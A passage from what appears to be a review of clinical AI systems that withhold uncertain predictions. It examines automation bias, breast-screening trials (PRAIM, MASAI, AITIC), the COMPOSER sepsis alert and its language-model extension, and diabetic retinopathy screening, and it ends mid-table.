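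Differences between the tasks could explain the opposite results. The volunteers answered one question about each photograph, so no other prediction on the screen could draw their attention. They also had to say whether an animal was there, whereas a clinician who overlooks a hidden condition can leave it untreated. The volunteers saw all four kinds of message in one session, on randomly assigned photographs, so a gradual loss of concentration is unlikely to explain their result.

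Their results also help explain why an uncertain prediction can do harm even when it is right half the time. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had judged correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misjudged. People and the model tend to find the same photographs hard, so most volunteers already agreed with the model's correct predictions and had little to gain from seeing them, but many were unsure about the photographs it misjudged and were easier to mislead. Showing the prediction changed answers on 11.6% of trials when volunteers were less confident and 4.5% when they were more confident.

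This overlap also limits what deferral can achieve. On the photographs the model had misjudged, volunteers who did not see its prediction were right only 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found something similar among doctors examining patients for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. The doctors were less confident in cases where incorrect AI advice led them to wrongly change their decision, and the AI's output was often unstable in those cases. Hiding the advice would have kept the AI from misleading these doctors, but they would still have had to decide cases they found hard.

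### Hidden answers that no clinician saw

A 2023 study of knee scans involved real clinicians but only simulated the abstention, and Jabbour and colleagues list it among the simulations. Forty clinicians in China looked for torn ligaments on 200 scans, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 readings, it led clinicians to correct 833 wrong diagnoses and abandon 132 right ones.

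The misleading answers were most common when the AI's score was neither very high nor very low. The researchers therefore proposed hiding its answer on 16 scans with scores between about 0.10 and 0.88. To estimate the benefit, they replaced each clinician's diagnoses of those scans made with AI with the same clinician's diagnoses from the round without it. In this estimate, misled diagnoses fell from 132 to 77 and total mistakes from 290 to 265. But no clinician saw a screen with a hidden answer. The researchers also chose the range of scores using the same readings as the estimate, so the estimate is probably too favourable.

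Hiding the AI's answers on the 16 scans prevented 25 mistakes across 640 readings. That gain would disappear if knowing the AI had abstained led clinicians to make just one extra mistake in every 26 of those readings, a fall in accuracy of about 4 points. The respiratory experiment found a fall of 7 points, though that could have been chance.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, found that suppressing predictions was better than showing them all when the human was more accurate than the model, but worse when the model was more accurate.

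### Showing uncertainty instead

If abstaining changes how clinicians decide, a system could instead show its answer with a confidence level. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests this as a safeguard against automation bias. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not. The tool's developers are now adding indicators of the model's certainty to the screen.

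The knee study gives reason for caution, because showing clinicians the AI's confidence did not stop low-confidence answers from misleading them. For each answer, the screen showed how often the AI had been right at similar scores, with a colour to highlight low figures, and the researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on answers with low confidence. Yet when the stated confidence was only 25%, clinicians were less accurate with the AI than without it. In interviews afterwards, they denied that the AI had misled them. People who do not notice an answer's influence are unlikely to correct for it, however clearly the screen shows the AI's confidence.

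Other research is more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. It lists confidence signals among the features that influenced this, along with good explanations and feedback on performance, so it doesn't isolate the effect of showing confidence. Three of the 11 studies still reported problems such as overreliance.

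A system can also convey uncertainty by listing several diagnoses. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The advice included the model's mistakes. Radiologists were most accurate with step-by-step reasoning, perhaps because they could check each step against the scan.

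Reasoning does not help everyone, however. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Explanations often change how much weight clinicians give to AI without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. For example, the highlighted X-rays used as explanations in the 2023 experiment did little to prevent errors.

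Another option is to delay the output until the clinician has recorded an opinion. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 physicians. The physicians scored 82% when they gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's and 85% when they saw the AI's first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 75% with conventional resources alone. The AI was usually right, so the trial does not show whether making their own assessment first protects physicians from bad advice. Bihorac cites a more direct test, in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

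### What the message should say

Neither Bondi and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues compared different wordings of the announcement, so advice on wording has to start from the likely causes of the errors.

A clinician who reads "The model defers to you" learns who should decide, but not why the system abstained or which diagnoses remain possible. If clinicians take a deferral as a sign that the patient is well, each message could include a correction, such as "No estimate for pneumonia. Pneumonia has not been ruled out." The confirmation that clinicians gave before their first AI case was evidently not enough. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training, which might help, although the physicians in Pakistan still followed flawed advice after 20 hours of training.

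If the visible scores are the problem, clearer wording may not solve it. The software could require the clinician to record a judgement on each condition whose score is hidden before it shows the other scores. This would make pneumonia harder to overlook, but it would add time to every deferral. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to estimate the likelihood of all three conditions, but only after showing them the visible scores.

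A system could also hide all its predictions for a patient whenever it is unsure about one of them. Clinicians could then not misread an incomplete set, but they would lose more useful information. The 23 patients with harmful predictions in the experiment had a total of 69 predictions, and hiding them all would have removed 41 that were mostly right along with 28 that were mostly wrong.

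## Trials and programmes of partial AI reading in breast screening

Researchers have tested partial AI reading in real breast screening care. Three large studies in Germany, Sweden and Spain covered nearly 600,000 women.

In ordinary double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram and sometimes meet to discuss it before deciding whether to recall the woman. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite reviews in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so their number is an important measure of whether a new reading method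 is safe.

### PRAIM: labels on only the clearest scans

PRAIM put into practice the decision-referral design that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, whom 12 German sites screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Software from the company Vara gave each examination a score for how suspicious it looked and labelled only the extremes:

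- It tagged 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist.
- For the most suspicious 1.5%, it waited for the radiologist's opinion. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious, an alert appeared, marked the suspicious area and asked for a second look.
- It gave no label to the remaining 42% or so.

Radiologists still read every scan and could overrule both the tags and the alerts.

An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the software. Both readers used it for only 41% of the women in the AI group. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

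In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. The alert appeared for only 2,233 of them, because the radiologist had already judged the others suspicious. Radiologists changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alerts could account for most of the adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That may overstate the benefit, since the alert went to one reader and the other may have flagged the same scan independently.

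Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts they saw. If many of the rejected alerts were correct, the German simulation was too optimistic. Follow-up should show how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

Counting interval cancers should also help show how much the extra detection benefits women. About 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct and in some women never will. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. If the additional diagnoses prevented later invasive cancers, interval cancers should eventually fall. Eisemann and colleagues planned to count them after two to three years but do not appear to have published results yet.

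### When radiologists choose which scans to read with AI

PRAIM did not assign women to the two groups at random. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read all the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer could not at first enlarge all four images of an examination together, and because a meeting to discuss a suspicious scan was easier if everyone had made their notes in the same program.

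As a result, the AI group contained more easy scans. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They tried several statistical methods on simulated data and chose overlap weighting, which gave unbiased results. This method first estimates the probability that a given set of readers would use the AI viewer for a scan with a given label. Suppose one pair used it for 80 of 100 scans tagged normal. Each of those 80 scans gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the other 20 gets 0.8, so both sets have a total weight of 16. Readers who always or never used the AI have almost no influence on the result.

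| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans tagged normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Screening found more cancers in the AI group both before and after statistical adjustment. The recall result depends much more on the adjustment, because the unadjusted recall rate was 16% higher with AI.

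Several checks support the adjustment. The results barely changed when Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, and a made-up intervention had almost no effect, as expected. However, the main analysis recorded only whether a scan had a "normal" tag. Among scans without the tag, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the other group had scores high enough for an alert. This small imbalance would favour the AI group, although weighting by readers may have removed it.

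Vara was closely involved in the study. The second author, Stefan Bunk, is the company's chief technology officer, according to HealthCapital's *AI-Supported Mammography Revolutionizes Breast Cancer Detection*. Christian Leibig, who led the earlier simulation, is also an author. Vara monitored its software's predictions throughout the study and updated the AI models three times, without using data from the study. The lead investigator, Alexander Katalinic, works at the University of Lübeck. The team has published its code and the anonymised data, so outsiders can test the adjustment.

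### Cancers in scans tagged normal

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the software had tagged normal (1.3 per 10,000), while those in the other group found 25 among 107,164 such scans (2.3 per 10,000). Radiologists using the AI viewer therefore found cancer in these scans about half as often.

Automation bias is one possible reason. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no label, and a quick look can miss a subtle cancer. But easy scans take less time anyway, and these rates are unadjusted and are based on 45 cancers. Radiologists using the viewer recalled women with "normal" tags slightly more often than the other group did (12 per 1,000 compared with 11), so the tag did not make them reluctant to recall.

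Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers, but its adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and its recalls 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. The calculation leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, which show up only in the interval-cancer count.

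### MASAI: one reader or two

MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, provides that count. A computer assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Unlike the radiologists in Germany, those in MASAI could not choose which scans to read with AI. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

The software, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists saw the score for every scan. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the scan without them. They were instructed to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

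Lång and colleagues describe how the cancers were distributed among the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The software failed to produce a score for the other 306 women, whose scans went to standard reading. This was the closest thing in the trial to abstention, but it affected fewer than 1% of women.

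The earlier experiments on cancer prevalence had found that readers' expectations affect how they read scans, and Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to make use of this effect. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew to be low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

In the full trial, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000), according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. They recalled 2.1% of women in that group and 1.9% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

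The final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Over about two years, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out an increase in interval cancers above a preset limit of 20%. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the AI strategy narrowly met that standard.

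Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", but the 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59), although Gommers and colleagues present these numbers without a statistical test.

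Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, which here counts interval cancers as missed, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. The higher sensitivity is indirect evidence of benefit, because each additional cancer found at screening raises the figure, even one that would never have harmed the woman. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

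Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would have been about 37. Many of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening round or not at all. Finding a cancer one round earlier may still help the woman, but two years of follow-up is too short to measure this.

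The results come from a single reading centre with one type of mammography machine. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone, and most had over five. A programme with less experienced staff might not match these results when it replaces two readers with one.

### AITIC: scans that no radiologist reads

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further by having no radiologist read low-risk scans. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), by Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, reports results for 31,301 women. The trial used the same version of Transpara as the Swedish trial. In the AI strategy, scans with scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

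Each woman's scan also had ordinary double reading without AI, so no woman depended on the software alone. This paired design allows a precise comparison, because both strategies faced the same cancers. It cannot compare interval cancers, however, since every woman had the benefit of both strategies. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main figures:

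| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False positive rate | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. But it also led to 14.8% more recalls, above the trial's limit of 5%, so it failed the non-inferiority test for recalls.

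The increase in recalls must have come from the scans that radiologists read with the AI's scores and marks, because leaving a scan unread cannot cause a recall. The percentages imply about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers detected, or roughly seven for each additional cancer. Ordinary double reading had about the same ratio of recalls to cancers found, so a programme that considers its current ratio acceptable might accept the extra recalls too. It would still need enough staff for the extra tests.

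The results differed by type of scan. With ordinary digital mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image, detection and recalls hardly changed, although radiologists read 65.5% fewer scans.

Together the strategies found 252 cancers, 54 of them only with AI and 24 only with ordinary reading. Of those 24, 11 were on scans that the software had classified as low-risk, and 13 were on scans that two radiologists had read with AI support and passed. In *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with its software to 54 missed without it. The figure of 11 excludes the 13 that the radiologists passed, so the like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54, which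 still favours the AI strategy.

Ten of the 11 cancers on low-risk scans were flagged by only one of the two ordinary readers. A system like MASAI's, with one reader for these scans, might therefore also have missed several, or about five if that reader were equally likely to be either of the two. Reading every low-risk scan once would have taken another 19,917 readings and found perhaps six more cancers, or one for every 3,300 scans. Leaving these scans unread reflects a judgement that radiologists can do more good by spending the time on other work.

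The saving also depends on how the software scores local women's scans. Transpara's developers had calibrated it so that about 70% of scans would score between 1 and 7. The actual share was 76% in Sweden and 64% in Spain. Tomosynthesis does not explain the gap, because the share in Spain was only 62% for ordinary mammograms. The NHS evaluation of Google's system also found that a threshold set on one group of women can produce quite different numbers in another.

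ScreenPoint Medical notes that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers using the software without a radiologist. A clinic that adopted the Spanish strategy would be using the product outside its approved purpose.

### Sorting by risk and sorting by uncertainty

In MASAI and AITIC, software sorts women by their estimated risk of cancer, not by the uncertainty of that estimate. A low score means that the software rated the scan as unlikely to show cancer, whether or not its ratings are reliable for scans of that kind. A system that abstains would instead refer a woman to radiologists when its prediction for her is unreliable, whatever her estimated risk.

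The two approaches would treat some women differently:

| Scan | MASAI | AITIC's AI strategy | Sorting by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, reliable estimate | One radiologist | No radiologist | Software decides |
| Low risk, unreliable estimate | One radiologist | No radiologist | Radiologists decide |
| High risk, unreliable estimate | Two radiologists | Two radiologists | Radiologists decide |
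| High risk, reliable estimate | Two radiologists | Two radiologists | Software decides |

The women most at risk from this difference are those whose low scores have little basis. Suppose dense tissue hides a tumour and the software gives the scan a score of 3. Under the Swedish design, one reader would examine the scan instead of two, and under the Spanish design, none would. If several networks gave the scan different scores, a rule based on their disagreement could send it to radiologists despite the low average.

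For most scans, however, sorting by risk gives much the same order as sorting by how close the probability of cancer is to 50%. Cancer is so rare in screening that even suspicious scans are usually normal. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer in about 7% of women with a score of 10 and in 28% of those flagged as the highest-risk 1%, compared with 0.02% of women with scores of 1 to 7. A well-calibrated model that referred the cases closest to 50% would therefore also refer the high-risk women first.

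Even the Dutch simulation by Verboom and colleagues, which was meant to sort by uncertainty, did not completely separate uncertainty from the predicted probability of cancer. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* reports that the strategy nearly matched double reading when it measured uncertainty as the entropy of the average probability of cancer. That entropy is highest at 50%, so the strategy would not send a woman's mammogram to radiologists if her average was very low but wrong.

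The approaches also give radiologists different mixes of scans. In MASAI, cancer was about 70 times as common in scans with two readers as in scans with one. In the Dutch simulation, cancer was slightly less common in the uncertain scans than in the certain ones. MASAI's evidence on how radiologists perform when they know that cancer is common may therefore not apply to a system that refers uncertain scans.

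PRAIM comes closest to abstention, because its software showed no prediction for scans in the middle of the range. But its "confidence" was also a suspicion score with two cut-offs, and a radiologist who saw no "normal" tag could infer that the scan was much more likely than average to show cancer. Across both groups, radiologists found cancer in 14 of every 1,000 women whose scans had no "normal" tag and in 0.2 of every 1,000 whose scans had one.

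### The comparison that is missing

PRAIM, MASAI and AITIC each compared some form of AI support with no AI, so none can separate the effect of withholding uncertain predictions from the effect of having the AI. A trial that measured the effect of withholding would need two groups of radiologists using the same AI, with one group seeing every prediction and the other seeing only the confident ones.

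In PRAIM, the additional cancers came most clearly from the alerts, which are predictions that the software showed. Also showing radiologists scores for the unlabelled scans might have helped them find still more cancers, or might have misled them.

MASAI withheld even less, since radiologists saw a score for every scan. No scan in its AI group was meant to have more readers than it would have had in the control group, so extra reading cannot explain the additional cancers detected. Radiologists probably found them because of the AI's marks, because they looked more closely at scans with high scores, or for both reasons.

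On the scans that radiologists read with AI support in AITIC, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that ordinary reading missed and missed 13 that ordinary reading found, for a net gain of 41. Leaving the low-risk scans unread lost 11 cancers, which reduced the overall gain to 30. Radiologists never read those low-risk scans with AI support, so the trial cannot show whether reading every scan with AI support would have recovered the 11 cancers or added more false alarms.

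Comparing results between countries does not fill the gap, because both the software and how it is used differ. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a report on the GEMINI study, notes that the benefits depend on both. It cites a 20.5% fall in recalls with AI in a Danish programme and a 14.8% rise in Spain. It also cites a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of the two readers for every scan, and screening found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls. The AI in that study never abstained, but the smaller gain could be due to different software or to the remaining reader having no support.

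If each woman were in only one group, a trial comparing the two displays directly would need about 600,000 women in each group, more than all three studies combined, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 6.4 and 6.0 cancers found per 1,000 women. A paired trial like the one in Córdoba, with separate teams reading the same scans under each display, would need far fewer women but more of radiologists' time. Verboom told RSNA that the Dutch strategy should ideally have a prospective trial too, to measure how much reading time it would save.

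## Sepsis alerts, eye screening and prescribing systems that withhold results

The breast-screening software mostly sorted women by their risk of cancer. COMPOSER, a sepsis alert developed at the University of California San Diego, withholds its prediction when a patient differs too much from those in its training data. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early antibiotics can prevent deaths, so hospitals want a warning as soon as possible, but staff who get many false alarms start to ignore alerts.

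### How COMPOSER recognises an unfamiliar patient

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, describe a neural network that makes a new prediction for each patient every hour. It uses 40 measurements and facts, such as heart rate, white blood cell count and age, and gives less weight to older measurements. Before it calculates a risk, it runs a novelty check based on conformal prediction:

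1. The developers stored two collections of past cases, one with sepsis and one without. They set limits on how much data a stored case could lack and how wrong the model could be about it.
2. The software condenses the new patient's data into a short list of numbers and measures how much it differs from the cases in each collection.
3. For each collection, it calculates the share of stored cases that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
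4. If that share is above 5% for either collection, the software calculates a risk score. Otherwise it labels the patient indeterminate for that hour.

Suppose each collection holds 1,000 cases. If 30 of the septic cases and 20 of the non-septic cases are at least as unusual as the new patient, the shares are 3% and 2%, and the system gives the patient no score. A rare illness, a typing error or missing blood results could make a patient look this unusual.

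Like other novelty detectors, the check misses ambiguous cases, so a patient who resembles many past patients gets a score even if that score is right at the alert threshold.

### What abstaining did in past records

Shashikumar and colleagues used the records of 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments in the UC San Diego and Emory University health systems. Out of more than 6 million hourly predictions, COMPOSER withheld about 20% of those for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. It abstained more often in intensive care, where it withheld about a quarter of the predictions for patients without sepsis.

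Abstaining does less harm in this setting than in a one-off test, because another prediction follows an hour later. In the median group of patients, COMPOSER withheld every prediction in the period before sepsis for only 1.1% of the patients who developed it.

False alarms were 77% to 85% less frequent than with a simpler neural network that always gave an answer. In Emory's intensive care units, the rate fell from 0.296 to 0.043 per patient per hour. At those rates, a full 20-bed unit would go from about six false alarms an hour to fewer than one.

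Abstention may not explain all of this, because the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's way of discounting old measurements. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. In the same units, 24.3% of COMPOSER's alarms were correct, compared with 23.0% for the simpler network. If COMPOSER also raised 85% fewer false alarms, the simpler network would have needed about six times as many correct alarms as COMPOSER, which is impossible because COMPOSER detected 79% of the hours before sepsis. The measures were evidently not all counted in the same way, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

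COMPOSER's advantage over a commercial alert from Epic, which makes electronic record systems, also depended on the department. In intensive care at San Diego, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, the false alarm rates were nearly equal, at 0.047 and 0.050 per patient per hour, although COMPOSER's alarms came earlier. San Diego later began using COMPOSER in its emergency departments.

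### Fewer deaths than expected

The alert went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 1,152 patients who had sepsis in the next five months with 5,065 from the previous two years. If a patient's score was above the threshold, a nurse who opened the chart saw an alert with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that there was no sign of infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last reply for more than half of the alerts.

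In-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis was 9.5%. A statistical model fitted to the earlier months had predicted 11.4% without the alert, so there were 22 fewer deaths than predicted. Of these patients, 53.4% received the full set of recommended early treatments, compared with an expected 48.4%.

Much of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would have risen without the alert. Mortality actually fell by less than one percentage point, from an average of 10.3% before the alert to 9.5%. Expecting a rise was reasonable because the new period covered a winter, when sepsis tends to be deadlier. But the 95% range for the expected rate was 9.8% to 13.0%, so the observed rate was only just below it.

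The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. EMS1 identifies it as the medical centre in Hillcrest, which Boussina and colleagues describe as a "safety net" hospital. The other is a specialist referral centre in La Jolla.

No hospital served as a control during those five months. The software was also not the only change, since staff had attended training sessions and nurses received frequent feedback after the launch. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that the project may have made staff more alert to sepsis in general. They did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

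### Why abstention cannot take the credit

Like the breast-screening studies, this one compared AI-assisted care to care without AI, so it cannot isolate the effect of abstaining. Fewer false alarms may well have made nurses take the remaining alerts more seriously, but the study could not test this.

The nurses may not have known when COMPOSER abstained. Alerts appeared only for scores above the threshold, and Boussina and colleagues describe no separate message for indeterminate patients. If there was none, a nurse could have mistaken a missing score for a low one.

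Shashikumar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They suggested dividing indeterminate patients by the amount of missing data and by the risk score the model would have given. Staff could then order blood tests for a patient with few recent results, while a patient with complete but unusual data might need a doctor's assessment. They also proposed tracking the weekly share of indeterminate patients, since a rise could mean that the model needs retraining.

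*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, finds this kind of gap throughout the field. Studies deal inconsistently with who should receive an alert, what should trigger escalation and whether staff can manage the number of alerts. The review concludes that the main obstacle may now be fitting predictions into clinical work.

### A language model for borderline scores

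The next version, COMPOSER-LLM, addresses the ambiguity that the novelty check ignores. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, lowered the alert threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 to catch more patients. Scores above 0.75 still trigger an alert directly. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, where most alarms are false, the software first consults the clinical notes:

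1. A language model searches the notes for signs such as fever, low blood pressure or a suspected bacterial infection. It answers yes or no for each sign three times, and the majority answer counts.
2. A separate calculator uses these answers to rank 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
3. The nurse gets an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

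In a test on live data from May and June 2024, the system ran silently, so staff saw no alerts.

| | COMPOSER | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Alerts that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

COMPOSER raised about three false alarms for every correct one, and the new version raised fewer than one per correct alarm. Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers counted false alarms. The system can send an alert when sepsis ranks anywhere in the top five, but they counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if sepsis ranked first. A nurse could therefore receive an unnecessary alert that the table does not count.

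The calculator seems to matter as much as the language model. The full design detected 72.1% of the patients with sepsis in an earlier set of records, compared with 34.4% when the researchers asked the language model directly whether a borderline patient had sepsis.

This system resolves uncertainty by searching the patient's record for more information, which saves clinicians time. But if the notes do not support sepsis, the software sends no alert, and nobody learns that the score was borderline. The novelty check is unchanged, so it is still unclear what to do with indeterminate patients.

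San Diego later switched its nurses to the new version. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares 2,539 alerts from before the switch in August 2024 with 1,978 from the eight months after it. Clinicians replied "no infection suspected" to 18–22% of the new alerts, down from 25–30%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but this difference could be due to chance. The abstract gives no mortality figures.

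Although the share of dismissed alerts fell, clinicians may have dismissed more alerts each month with the new version, because the totals work out to about 127 alerts a month before the switch and 247 after it. The increase in alerts could reflect a different way of counting, since Boussina and colleagues had reported 235 a month soon after the original launch.

A more recent randomised trial in the same health system tested a different tool, a language model that reviews the charts of patients with sepsis and shows doctors whether treatment meets a national quality standard (UC San Diego Health, 2026). Compliance with the standard improved, but 30-day mortality did not change significantly. The tool assesses treatment and does not predict who will develop sepsis, so the trial provides no evidence about abstention.

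### Eye photographs that the software rejects

In screening for diabetic retinopathy, patients usually do learn that the software has abstained. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can cause blindness. A nurse or technician photographs the retina, and software checks the image for damage. If the image is too blurred or dark, the software labels it ungradable and returns no diagnosis.

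Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, studied Google's system at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. It could reject an image for a small blur or dark area even if the rest showed clear signs of disease. Many clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the photographs, and slow internet connections delayed the results.

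The study's rules sent patients with ungradable images to an eye specialist. For some, this meant a long journey and a day without pay, even though their eyes might be healthy. Nurses who expected this outcome discouraged some patients from taking part. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist first reviewed the rejected photographs and the patient's record, which spared some patients the trip. A person can often read an image that the software rejects, so remote review can resolve an abstention without the expense of a visit.

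Ungradable results were much rarer in the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise IDx-DR, the first system allowed to diagnose retinopathy without a doctor. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that IDx-DR gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whose disease status the researchers could establish. Operators could retake poor photographs and use eye drops to widen the pupils before giving up. This figure is not directly comparable with the Thai one, which is based on images rather than patients, but good equipment and repeat attempts do make ungradable results less common.

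A referral protects patients only if they attend. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye test during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group had the test, while only 22% of the others completed an eye examination within six months. Of the 25 in the AI group with abnormal results, 16 (64%) saw a specialist. Patients who are told only that the photograph was unusable have less reason to go than those with an abnormal result, so their attendance may be closer to 22%.

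### Counting the patients without a result

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have retinopathy that needs treatment. The software grades the photographs of 80 of these 100 and detects the disease in 72. It reports a sensitivity of 72/80, or 90%. The other 20 have ungradable photographs and receive a referral. If specialists correctly diagnose everyone who attends, the sensitivity for all 100 patients depends on how many of the 20 go:

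| Patients with disease but no result who see a specialist | Cases found | Sensitivity for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
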